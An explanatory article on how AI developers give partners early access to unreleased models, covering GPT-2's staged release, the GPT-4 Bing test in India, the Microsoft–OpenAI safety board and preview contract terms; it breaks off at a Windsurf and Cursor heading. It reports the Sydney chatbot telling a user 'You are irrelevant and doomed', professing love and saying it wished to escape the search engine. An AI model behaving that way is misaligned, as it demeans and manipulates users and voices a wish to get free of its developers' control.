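# Early access to unreleased AI models: how partners and clients get them, and who oversees it

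## What early access is and why developers give it

Early access means that the company developing an AI model lets selected outside organisations use it before releasing it to customers at large. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, confirmed earlier than it had intended that "early access customers" were testing a model the public had not heard of. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had left a draft blog post in an unsecured data store, where security researchers and the magazine Fortune read it. A spokesperson then told Fortune that trials with a small group of customers were standard practice across the industry.

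In the draft, Anthropic called the model Claude Mythos and explained why it would let a few organisations use it first. The model was expensive to run and not ready for general release. Anthropic also wanted to learn about risks its own tests might miss, above all in cybersecurity, and to give organisations time to fix their software before attackers had similarly powerful tools.

### From internal use to general availability

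A new model usually reaches the public in four steps. First, the developer's staff use it. Anthropic, for example, opened an early version of Mythos to employees on 24 February 2026, after reviewing its alignment (whether the model behaves as its makers intend). The date is from Anthropic's system card, its published report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, as cited in the LessWrong post *From Claude Mythos‘ system card*. Next, the developer gives chosen outsiders early access. It may then release the model as a preview, a label that carries weaker promises of support and stability. The last step is general availability, when any eligible customer can use the model under the ordinary terms.

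Developers merge or skip these steps, and they use labels such as "preview" inconsistently. Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available and let only a limited set of partners use it, for defensive security work. Other previews are open to any customer who switches them on.

Microsoft, which offers other developers' models inside its own products, has published definitions of its model labels. An experimental model is for early trials and may have significant limits in availability, reliability or performance. A preview model is an early access model that may later become generally available. Microsoft advises customers not to use either kind in production (work that a business depends on), and may change or remove both without notice. Generally available models come with established reliability and support, and the default model is usually the generally available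 one that Microsoft recommends. Although Microsoft's page defines "experimental" and "preview" separately, it also uses them as synonyms.

The label describes only how ready a model is. What happens to a customer's data depends on who runs the model. If Microsoft hosts a preview itself, its usual product terms and data protection commitments apply. If an independent company runs it, the commitments depend on that company's terms. For example, Claude Fable 5, a close relative of Mythos, is a preview in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Anthropic retains data from its use under Anthropic's own terms. Microsoft leaves the model switched off until a customer's administrator turns it on. Yet Anthropic had put the same model on general release on 9 June 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). A developer can therefore consider a model finished while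 it is still a preview in the product where most of a company's employees use it.

The snapshot, the safeguards, the price and the developer's right to read what users type can also change between steps. A snapshot is one saved version of a model that the developer is still training or adjusting, so a good result in March may not hold for the version on sale in June. Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use, such as trained refusals and filters on inputs and outputs. Anthropic released one model in two configurations: Fable 5, for general use, with extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted. The partners got the more dangerous version, and restricting access to them helped limit harmful use, as the extra safeguards did for general users.

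### The parties and their motives

Developers hope early access will help them find faults and make sales. When OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, opened its first commercial service to selected customers, it said that the service would bring in revenue and that work with partners would show what problems arise in real use (OpenAI, 2020). The documents that Anthropic left exposed in 2026 included plans for a retreat at an English manor where the heads of large European companies would try unreleased Claude capabilities. Some observers suspect that developers also want publicity. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares Anthropic's conduct with OpenAI's in 2019, when OpenAI stressed the dangers of a model while keeping it from nearly everyone, but allows that Anthropic's caution may be justified. The suspicion is hard to test from outside because a restriction that reduces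 risk also advertises the model's power.

Two kinds of customer get early access. Integrators build the model into products they offer to others, and early access gives them time to adapt those products before their rivals can start. Clients use the model in their own work. For clients who defend computer systems, the purpose of early access is the head start, and *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) explains the reasoning under the name "differential access". Developers often decide who may use a cyber capability based on the harm it could do, without considering whether defenders could use it safely. Refusing everyone then leaves defenders worse off, because attackers may still get similar abilities by using freely available models that are slightly behind the best, stealing a model, or building their own.

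The remedy proposed there is to restrict access more tightly as risk rises. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities widely, manage access to medium-risk ones with identity checks and priority for certain defenders, and deny the riskiest by default to all but a few selected defenders. Most defenders would be left out of that last group, including small organisations with weak security staff, so the proposal favours early users whose work protects others, such as software suppliers. The argument also implies that a head start is temporary. If attackers will have comparable tools within months, early access helps only those who can find and repair flaws in that time.

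A cloud host supplies the computers and often the sales channel, and it wants its customers to find the newest models on its own platform. Amazon's Bedrock platform was one route to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 when about 20 partners received it in June 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US*. External evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, want enough time with a version close to the final one and freedom to report what they find. Governments want to know what a model can do before foreign states and criminals can use it. They have also begun to want a say in who gets early access, and the US government approved the names of the GPT-5.6 partners. One company can hold several of these roles at once. Microsoft, for example, hosts models, builds them into Copilot and employs a large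 staff who use them.

### Product work and safety testing

The written rules for safety testing access differ from those for product work. In December 2024 OpenAI invited researchers to apply for early access to its next models. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* presents the programme as an addition to internal tests, outside testers and the American and British AI safety institutes. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) allowed use for safety research only, barred researchers from sharing their access, and let OpenAI review their prompts and the model's answers or end their access. By contrast, a company building a product wants the model to stay available and behave consistently, and has no particular reason to look for dangers.

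One programme often serves both purposes, because the same use can show how useful a model is and how much harm it could do. When a bank runs a new model over its own code, the bank learns whether the model finds flaws worth fixing, and the developer learns how much the model would help an attacker. OpenAI's 2020 service began with Reddit and the study-aid company Quizlet, alongside researchers at the Middlebury Institute who studied how extremists might misuse language models. Anthropic described its March 2026 customers as testers.

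The mixture weakens the results as evidence of safety. A customer who reports no trouble may not have looked for any, and a tester who hopes to receive the next model has a reason to soften criticism of this one. To address the second problem, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" that would decide who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access over unflattering findings, and testing would cover a wider range of uses.

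### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Much of this practice goes back to GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and released in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the plan and its results. OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters (the values that training adjusts) in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. It held back the larger versions for fear of fake news, impersonation and automated spam. Meanwhile, it gave research partners at Cornell, Middlebury, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin the larger models under a legal agreement, a secure interface for generating text with them, or both.

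By November, OpenAI had found people discussing misuse on public forums but little sign that anyone was carrying it out, and it released the full model. The delay may have helped, or the danger may have been small from the start. The delay was also less effective than it seemed, because students at Brown University copied the method and published a similar model before the nine months were over. Solaiman and her co-authors conceded that secrecy was no longer a workable strategy once OpenAI had described the model and released its smaller versions.

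OpenAI changed the method with GPT-3 in June 2020. It kept the model on its own computers and sold access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text and receive the model's continuation. The service opened as a private beta. Anyone could apply and OpenAI picked from the applicants, though the beta is sometimes described as invitation-only. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* reported that use was free for the first two months and open only to qualified customers. Before a customer's app could go live, OpenAI reviewed it, asking who its end users were, how open-ended it was and how the customer would deal with misuse.

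Private access to GPT-3 grew quickly. By the time OpenAI removed the restriction, it had counted more than 300 applications and "tens of thousands" of developers, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*. OpenAI said progress on safety allowed it to open access.

### The case for staged release, and where it fails

In a staged release, a developer gives successively larger groups of users access to a model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places this approach near the closed end of a range that runs from models no one outside the developer can use to models whose components are all public, and describes the intervals between stages as time for monitoring and research. The case for staged release is that testing cannot catch every problem. OpenAI said at the GPT-5.6 launch that "no evaluation can represent every product configuration,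 multi-step attack, or real-world workflow". If some problems will appear only in use, it is better that they appear while few people are exposed and the developer can still withdraw access.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 gives this some support. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) recounts how the company prepared for political disinformation and capped the length of the model's outputs to hinder it. A pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on violations. The misuse that OpenAI met in practice included spam for dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies, and the company stopped hundreds of actors in all. This evidence comes from the company that ran the service and had an interest in expanding it, and nobody compared this with a broad release. Still, it is hard to see how laboratory tests alone would have corrected the mistake about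 output length.

Early access involves fewer sessions than a public release, however, so it can miss rare faults. If a fault occurs in one session in 100,000, a trial of 10,000 sessions has about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it, while in a public release with ten million sessions it will occur about a hundred times. A developer that admits only trustworthy organisations also excludes most of the people who would try to abuse the model. Early access is therefore better at exposing accidents and poor performance than deliberate abuse, unless the developer pays someone to attack the model.

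Withdrawing access also has limits. The scholar Toby Shevlane uses the term structured access for arrangements in which the developer keeps the model behind an interface it controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises these arrangements as allowing the developer to enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access. Revoking access blocks further requests but doesn't take back the answers a user has already received, which in security work may include a list of unrepaired flaws.

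Revoking access does not stop people from using a model once they have its weights, the stored values of its parameters, because anyone with a copy can run the model without permission. In 2022 Stability AI began releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, starting with a hosted version, but the weights leaked 12 days later, as Solaiman recounts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that after an open release the developer has a written usage policy but no technical control over use, and that outsiders can remove a model's safety training in an afternoon. OpenAI published the weights of each size of GPT-2, so its staged release gave it time but no way to withdraw any version. Sharing a model privately also risks losing control of the weights, and Solaiman and colleagues noted that each added partner raises the chance of a leak or a hack.

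### Six questions for every case

Early access ranges from four research groups to tens of thousands of software developers, so the number of users is weak evidence of how carefully an AI company proceeded. We can compare cases by asking the same six questions about each. GPT-2 can serve as a trial of these questions because OpenAI published a summary of its agreement with partners.

- Who chose the users? OpenAI did, after long negotiation with each candidate. No neutral board had a part in it.
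- Which version did they get? They got larger models than the public had at the time.
- What had the developer and others tested beforehand? Less than the question assumes: the partners' research was itself a large part of the testing, and it ran alongside OpenAI's own work on bias, detection and misuse.
- Who could stop it? Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice. Today's arrangements are more tangled, since a developer, a cloud host, an integrator and a client may each control one link. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) makes the general point that no organisation holds the whole chain from model to deployment.
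- Whom did the developer tell? OpenAI named its four partners in public. Anthropic's customers of March 2026 came to light through a misconfigured website.
- Who bore the harm? The agreement sharply limited OpenAI's liability and left the partner's unlimited. The published summary contains no term for anyone outside the contract, such as the target of a disinformation campaign written with a leaked copy.

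## GPT-4 in Bing: a partner's test and a joint safety board, 2022–2023

OpenAI alone decided which four research groups could use the larger GPT-2 models, but it had much less control over Microsoft, its partner for GPT-4. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI, supplied the supercomputers OpenAI used to develop its models, and wanted to build GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India and, according to several later accounts, did so without the board's approval.

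### How the joint board was meant to work

Microsoft (2023) described the board in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The companies set up its processes in 2021, before any law or public pledge called for such a review. They defined capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger a review of models "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment". Downstream deployment means building a model into a product, as Microsoft did with Bing.

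For each review, staff from both companies prepared written material. They drew on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, its internal rules for building AI products, and on OpenAI's experience with earlier models. The material recorded how they had looked for, measured and tried to reduce possible harms. It covered testers' attacks on the model and, "as appropriate", evaluations by third parties, so the companies could decide whether any outsider tested a model before the board considered it. The review also included "model capability discovery", or finding out what the model could do.

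Microsoft then carried out a second review, without OpenAI, of the model inside the finished product. Both reviews are useful because a model may produce abuse when tested on its own but rarely in a product with filters, or pass a short test but go wrong in a product that encourages long conversations.

Microsoft described what the board examined in much more detail than what powers it had. It named no members, gave no voting rule and did not explain what would happen if the board objected. For decisions about its own products, Microsoft described an internal chain of command that included a Responsible AI Council under its president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. This suggests that the board's role was more to review releases than to block them. Yet both the critics of the India test and Microsoft's spokesman later spoke of the board's approval as something a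 release should have.

It is also unclear whether a small trial counted as deployment. Search companies often try changes on a fraction of their users, and an engineer could see such a trial as a step before release. But users in the trial receive the model's answers just as they would after a release.

### The trial in India

Microsoft began examining GPT-4 in the late summer of 2022, according to its paper on the product's safety work, *The new Bing* (2023). Microsoft and OpenAI did extensive red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They tested the model without additional safeguards, trying to draw out harmful responses and find ways to misuse it. Other experts then red-teamed the Bing product itself in several rounds, and another group used it in ordinary ways to look for faults. By the time OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023, Microsoft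 had been working with it for about half a year.

Bing users in India meanwhile had access to a chatbot code-named Sydney. The name is older than GPT-4. Microsoft told reporters in February 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. Because the name covered more than one model, outsiders later found it hard to tell which model each user had talked to.

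On 23 November 2022 a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had become rude after Gupta compared it with a robot called Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report the chatbot, it replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic but noted that they resembled those Bing's users received three months later. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* (2023) points out that Gupta had also sworn at the chatbot. This makes the exchange less typical of a search session, but a public product has to cope with angry users.

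Nobody on the forum could help. Semafor reported that the customer service representative did not understand the complaint and asked whether it concerned Bing. Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. Few people noticed the thread until February 2023, when Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping company Nomic, came across it. Schmidt thought Microsoft had also tested Sydney in Indonesia.

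If the posts are authentic, the trial exposed a serious fault more than two months before Bing's launch, which is what developers hope early access will do. But the news did not reach the people who could act on it. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of advertising and web services, wrote after the launch that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with no complaints of this kind. According to Semafor, he later conceded that the team's analysis seemed to have missed a few.

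The research groups that tested GPT-2 had signed an agreement with OpenAI and knew what they were testing. The users in India were members of the public who did not know they were trying GPT-4, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). They had no reason to treat a strange answer as a test finding, and anyone who complained on the support forum reached staff who seemed not to know about the trial. It is unclear whether GPT-4 or an older model wrote the replies that Gupta posted.

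### The launch and the "Sydney" conversations

Microsoft launched the new Bing as a preview in February 2023, gradually admitting people from a waiting list. News reports called it "ChatGPT-powered". Microsoft later said that it ran on GPT-4, among other technologies, so people admitted in February were using a model that OpenAI had not yet announced.

Within days some of them had disturbing conversations. The chatbot told Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine and that it was in love with him. Scott told Roose he was glad the discussion was happening in the open, and that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

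Scott had a point, because months of red teaming had not kept this behaviour out of the launched product. But Microsoft had also tested a chatbot outside the laboratory, and a user in that test had reported much the same behaviour. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, asked whether Microsoft had known in November how the chatbot could behave and had gone ahead anyway. Parakhin's remarks suggest that Microsoft had overlooked the complaint. That is hardly better for a company that presents field trials as part of its safety work, because a trial can't protect later users if nobody reads the results.

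In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to go slowly in building GPT-4 into Bing. Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023) summarises the warning that it might take time to reduce the inaccurate and strange responses. Microsoft went ahead. This warning concerned the public product and is separate from the advice against the India test, which came to light only in 2026.

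### What Microsoft repaired

Microsoft traced the strange replies to long conversations. Each time someone writes to the chatbot, Bing sends the model that message, the recent conversation, the top search results and the "metaprompt", standing instructions on how to behave. As a conversation grows, it makes up more of what the model receives, while the instructions stay the same length. Because the conversation includes the model's own earlier replies, a hostile or sentimental exchange may reinforce itself. Microsoft did not give this explanation. Jordi Ribas, who led its work on search, wrote only that very long sessions could "confuse the underlying chat model".

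Microsoft's first fix was to limit conversations to five turns, a turn being one message and one reply. It soon began to raise the limit. It also made Bing politely decline to continue when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney. Microsoft's turn limit addressed a fault that users had already encountered, unlike OpenAI's cap on the length of GPT-3's outputs. Microsoft could apply the limit to everyone at once because it ran the service.

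The limit also cut off harmless conversations that needed more than five turns. Microsoft also filtered both what users wrote and what the model produced, and Bing could then withhold an answer, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search results. Users had to sign in with a Microsoft account, which let the company act against those who broke its rules. Microsoft was changing the product daily during the preview.

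To find out whether such changes helped, Microsoft built a partly automatic test. Its experts wrote templates for conversations that might lead to harmful content, and a second chatbot played the user in those conversations with Bing. GPT-4 then labelled the transcripts, following guidelines that Microsoft had adapted from those of its language experts. The experts refined the adapted guidelines until GPT-4's labels largely agreed with people's. Microsoft used the labels to calculate how well Bing avoided harmful content.

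This allows a company to repeat thousands of conversations after each change, which human testers could not do. It is weaker at finding new kinds of failure, because the templates cover only what their writers thought of. Before February 2023, they might not have thought to test for a search engine declaring its love to a user. Using GPT-4 to grade a product built on GPT-4 also carries some risk, since the model may miss the same problems in both roles. Microsoft added new cases as they came up in the preview, so the preview remained part of the testing.

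### The dispute over the India test

The India test became a public issue in June 2024, when nine current and former OpenAI employees accused the company of recklessness and secrecy. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and resigned in April 2024. In a New York Times article, he described how Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022, which some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did not have the safety board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new version more widely.

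Kokotajlo was passing on what others had told him. His account is also hard to reconcile with Parakhin's claim that there had been no complaints of this kind. If both men were right, reports of strange behaviour reached the safety board but not Parakhin, the executive responsible for the product.

Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, disputed the whole account and said the tests in India had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, did not address the test in her published statement. She said OpenAI was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate was important.

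Microsoft's denial influenced coverage of the complaint. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* told readers looking for startling allegations that they would be disappointed, and noted that Microsoft denied Kokotajlo's only specific complaint. Outsiders had no published record of the board's decisions to check either account against.

Microsoft later withdrew the denial and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. Sources conflict on when. Madhyamam Online places the confirmation after the New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. But The Lowdown Blog (2024) posted a copy of the Times article in June 2024, and it already includes the statement that Shaw "initially denied" the claims. The Times is unlikely to have added "initially" unless Microsoft had changed its position, so the reversal probably came within weeks of the denial.

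Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker drew on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. According to Madhyamam Online's summary of their findings, OpenAI had advised against the test in India, and Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's clearance. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, told the reporters that the episode was "kind of completely ignored".

According to the same summary, OpenAI's leadership did not learn of the test at the time. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's advice against the test, because someone there must have known of the plan in order to object. "Leadership" most likely means the directors who oversaw the company. Kokotajlo's account also fits if OpenAI staff knew what Microsoft intended and the safety board learned only afterwards that the test had begun.

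Nobody now seems to dispute that an early GPT-4 ran in Bing in India in 2022. The claim that the test lacked approval has wider support than it had in 2024. It appears in Kokotajlo's account, in the New Yorker's, and in research for a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, but these accounts may share some sources inside OpenAI. Microsoft reportedly confirmed the model and the country, but not the lack of approval. The New Yorker reported that OpenAI advised against the test, and the claim that the safety board did nothing afterwards comes from Kokotajlo.

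Shaw's reference to a "predecessor" also seems to conflict with Microsoft's 2023 paper, which dates the joint board's processes to 2021 and lists GPT-4 among the models that went through them. Both accounts can be true if the board began under another name or in a looser form, but then it is less certain which body should have cleared the India test and how firm its rules were at the time.

### What OpenAI's directors heard

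The Deployment Safety Board was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors needed to know what the safety board had approved and depended partly on Altman to tell them.

In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint safety body had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises this account by Hagey, who drew on insiders. Hagey also found that Altman did not tell the directors about the India test. According to the New Yorker, another director, Tasha McCauley, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

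The directors dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. The India test was only one of many grievances, but it shows how little use the directors could make of a safety board when they heard about its decisions by word of mouth. If they had received its written decisions directly, Toner could have checked the three claimed approvals the same day and found only one.

Similar complaints came up in May 2026, when a court heard Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. McCauley testified that the directors had had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Piedmont Exedra reported. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described a different incident, in which Altman wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*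 (Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati answered "no" when lawyers asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth.

Musk's lawyer made a similar claim about GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4, while questioning David Schizer, an expert on charity governance. The lawyer said that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely said that it needed none. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was paid for his opinion and had to assume the facts. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the jury rejected Musk's suit later that month. The suit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, so the verdict does not settle what happened to the safety reviews.

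### When a joint board can bind

A joint board binds an integrator only if the integrator cannot release the model without the board's approval. If the accounts of the India test are right, Microsoft could release GPT-4 to the public without any further action by OpenAI or the board. In that case, OpenAI's objections were only advisory, and by these accounts Microsoft disregarded OpenAI's advice twice, before the India test and before the launch.

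A developer can give a joint safety board more force in two obvious ways. It can run the model on computers it controls and open each new use only after the board has recorded its approval, or it can sign a contract that makes an unapproved release a breach, with a penalty large enough to matter. Neither would have been easy for OpenAI, because Microsoft owned the computers and a young company is unlikely to penalize the partner that supplies its funding and hardware. The first method is simple with a smaller integrator, because it reaches the model through the developer's own service.

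A strict rule also has drawbacks. Microsoft was changing Bing every day during the preview, and no board could have examined every change, so the companies would have had to say which ones needed approval. A workable rule might cover every new model and every new group of people outside the two companies. It would have applied to the India test, no matter how few users took part.

Approval beforehand would not have been enough. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the strange behaviour while there was still time to delay the wider release, but let it proceed. To act then, the board would have needed the power to halt a test already under way, a way to receive complaints directly, and members willing to use that power even though both companies stood to gain from the launch. Microsoft and its critics nearly agreed on one remedy, an authority outside the companies. In the paper that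 described the board, Microsoft supported government licensing for the most capable models, which would let regulators act swiftly on information from licensees. Kokotajlo wanted a "democratically accountable" body to oversee companies that were racing each other in secret.

It is unclear whether the joint board still exists in 2026. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it expected the process to "evolve over time". OpenAI has since created its own Safety Advisory Group, which receives a scorecard of a model's risks and advises the company's leaders, according to the Sun Journal. There is no sign that this group took over the joint board's work, and an internal group of advisers has no authority over a partner. Before the launch of GPT-4o in 2024, when time for testing was short, OpenAI's leaders also agreed to release an earlier, already tested version if the tests found anything alarming. A partner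 with a launch date to meet would find a safety board's refusal easier to accept if it could ship such a version instead.

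## Preview contracts and withdrawn access: Windsurf and Cursor

Microsoft could disregard OpenAI's advice partly because it owned the computers that ran GPT-4. Most integrators instead reach a model through the developer's service, under a contract the developer wrote, and the developer can change or withdraw the model while their products depend on it. If the model is a preview, the developer also drops most of the promises it makes about finished models.

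### Warranty, liability and indemnity

A warranty is a promise about how a service will perform. Liability is what a company must pay when its service causes a loss. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's costs if an outsider makes a claim against it, such as a claim of copyright infringement.

In its services agreement of May 2025, OpenAI applies one set of rules to anything it labels "alpha, beta, preview, early access, or evaluation", so the choice of label makes no legal difference. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) repeat these rules and override the services agreement if the two conflict. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* set out its ordinary promises, and its *Service Specific Terms* list the exceptions for previews. The table compares what the two companies offer.

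| | OpenAI, finished service | OpenAI, preview | Anthropic, finished service | Anthropic, preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty of performance | The service will work largely as documented | None | None | None |
| Usual limit on what the developer pays for a loss | The customer's fees for the past 12 months | Nothing | The customer's fees for the past 12 months | $1,000, or the past 12 months' fees if lower |
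| Indemnity against intellectual property claims | Yes, with exceptions | No | Yes, for paid use, with exceptions | No obligation |

An integrator that pays Anthropic $200,000 a year could therefore recover up to $200,000 for a direct loss caused by a finished model but no more than $1,000 for one caused by a preview, and this gap widens as the integrator spends more.

Software companies have long used such terms. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' contracts, found OpenAI's clause in the January 2026 edition too, and clauses of the same type on 281 of 343 platforms (*No liability for Beta Services*, 2026). Microsoft offers previews on Azure, its cloud platform, for "optional evaluation". A reseller's copy of the Microsoft cloud agreement excludes previews from the company's limited warranties and its service level agreements, promises about matters such as uptime.

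Even a very large buyer may not get better terms for a preview. On 30 April 2026, the US government's purchasing agency approved a version of OpenAI's agreement that removes the customer's duty to indemnify OpenAI and promises refunds for discontinued services. That version still excludes all liability for previews. The indemnity change may have come more from legal limits than from bargaining, because federal agencies generally may not accept open-ended debts.

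### Live products and notice of changes

The companies differ most on whether a customer may put a preview into a live product. Under Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, customers may only evaluate and test a preview. They may not use it commercially or disclose its output to a third party. Google can lift these limits in writing, including in a product's documentation. Unless it does, an integrator can't show its own customers any of the preview's output. Google Cloud also has a programme for test users. It accepts them at its sole discretion and may add terms for each product they test.

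Anthropic now warns only that previews "may not be suitable for production use", whereas an earlier edition of its *Service Specific Terms* said that they were not suitable. OpenAI lets customers decide whether to use previews in production, at their own risk. Both companies therefore let an integrator sell a product built on a preview, but accept almost no responsibility for the consequences.

For a finished service, OpenAI promises to tell customers when an update materially reduces what the service can do. Customers then have five business days to decide whether to leave, and those who leave must give thirty days' notice. Preview customers have no such right, and OpenAI may change a preview at any time without notice. Anthropic offers previews "on a temporary basis". It may also change or end a trusted access programme, which gives selected customers models or features that others lack,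 "with notice, if any". The programme's terms determine whether those customers get a warning.

Developers have a good reason to keep this freedom, because waiting thirty days to repair a dangerous fault would leave people exposed to it. But that doesn't justify failing to tell customers about the change. A developer could change the model at once and notify its customers within the hour, so they could retest their products or switch them off.

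### Confidentiality, test results and stored data

OpenAI's terms could make it hard for an integrator to warn others about a serious fault in a preview. Information is confidential if the customer should reasonably understand it to be, which probably covers the existence of a model OpenAI has not announced. Neither side may make a public statement about their relationship without the other's written permission. The customer owns the answers it receives and could perhaps publish a bad one, but these restrictions would make it hard to explain where the answer came from.

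xAI, which develops the Grok models, goes further and makes every beta confidential. Google's ban on disclosing output stops a tester from publishing examples unless Google has agreed. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is more open about its services in general. Customers may publish the results of benchmarks if they supply everything needed to repeat the test and allow AWS to test their products in return. The right is valuable because it lets other people check the result, although it may not free a customer to discuss a preview that AWS has shown it in confidence.

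These restrictions don't prevent an integrator from reporting a fault privately. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to use customers' feedback, and both benefit from receiving it. The restrictions mainly affect other integrators and the public, who may never learn what the integrator found.

A preview can also change whether customers' data is kept. If Anthropic designates a model as a "Covered Model", it may keep and review what customers send and receive, even if it previously agreed to keep nothing. An integrator may have promised a law firm that no AI company will store its documents. Switching to a Covered Model breaks that promise, and the law firm cannot tell from the product's screen that anything has changed.

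Other companies' terms carry different risks. OpenAI does not promise that content in a preview will be secure or safe from loss. An earlier edition of its *Service Terms* also allowed it to use that content to improve its services, but the current edition omits that sentence. In older terms for one Azure preview, Microsoft advised customers not to process personal data there and warned that the preview's privacy and security measures might be weaker than usual. According to ConductAtlas' *Beta Service Content Deletion on Termination*, AWS may delete what a customer has stored in a beta when access ends, and does not guarantee that it will move that content to the finished service.

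### A support tool that goes wrong

Suppose a firm sells accounting software to small businesses, with a support assistant built on an OpenAI preview. The firm pays OpenAI $6,000 a year. One night OpenAI changes the model without notice. The next morning a bakery owner asks how to clear an error message, and the assistant recommends resetting the database. The reset erases a month of invoices, and the bakery loses $40,000.

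OpenAI knew that the model had changed, but not that a bakery's accounts depended on it. The software firm, which knew what the assistant was for, was unaware of the change, and the bakery probably was too. The main agreements of OpenAI and Anthropic don't require an integrator to tell its users that a product runs on a preview. Anthropic does require integrators to warn users that factual statements may be false and should be checked. That warning would have been the same before and after the change, so it would have given the bakery no reason to take more care that morning.

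OpenAI could have prevented the harm by keeping the old snapshot available until its customers had tested the new one. The firm itself could have used a finished model, blocked any advice to delete data, or had an employee approve such advice first. It could also have tested the model each morning with a fixed set of questions. Such a test would reveal a large change but could easily miss a small one. If the new model gives dangerous advice once in 200 answers, a test of 100 questions has only about a 39 per cent chance of catching it.

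The firm can't recover its losses from OpenAI, which accepts no liability for previews and makes the customer responsible for judging whether answers are accurate and suitable. It could recover at most $1,000 from Anthropic. With a Google preview, the firm would have broken its contract just by letting the bakery use the model, unless Google had allowed it. Even if the firm had used a finished OpenAI model, it could normally have recovered no more than $6,000, and perhaps less, because OpenAI's agreement generally excludes indirect losses such as lost profits.

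The bakery signed none of these terms. Its contract is with the software firm, which may have limited its own liability similarly. OpenAI's agreement gives no rights to third parties, so the bakery can't sue for a breach of it. But two companies can't waive a third party's legal rights, and the bakery might still have a claim against either company for negligence or under a statute.

If the bakery sued OpenAI and won, the software firm would have to pay OpenAI's damages and legal fees, even though OpenAI made the change and nobody had told the firm about it. OpenAI's indemnity requires customers to cover these when a claim relates to their own applications, with no exemption for previews. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower. Its customers must cover claims related to forbidden uses and to the data that they or their users enter, but not every claim about their products. A court might have to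 decide whether the bakery's question counted as such data.

One can defend this arrangement because the firm chose to use a preview, knew the setting and could have added checks. It also gives integrators a strong reason to test before they launch. But it gives the developer very little reason to announce changes, and testing before launch could not have shown the firm how a later version would behave. A better rule might make the developer bear at least part of any loss that a change causes before customers are told about it.

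### How Windsurf and Cursor lost access

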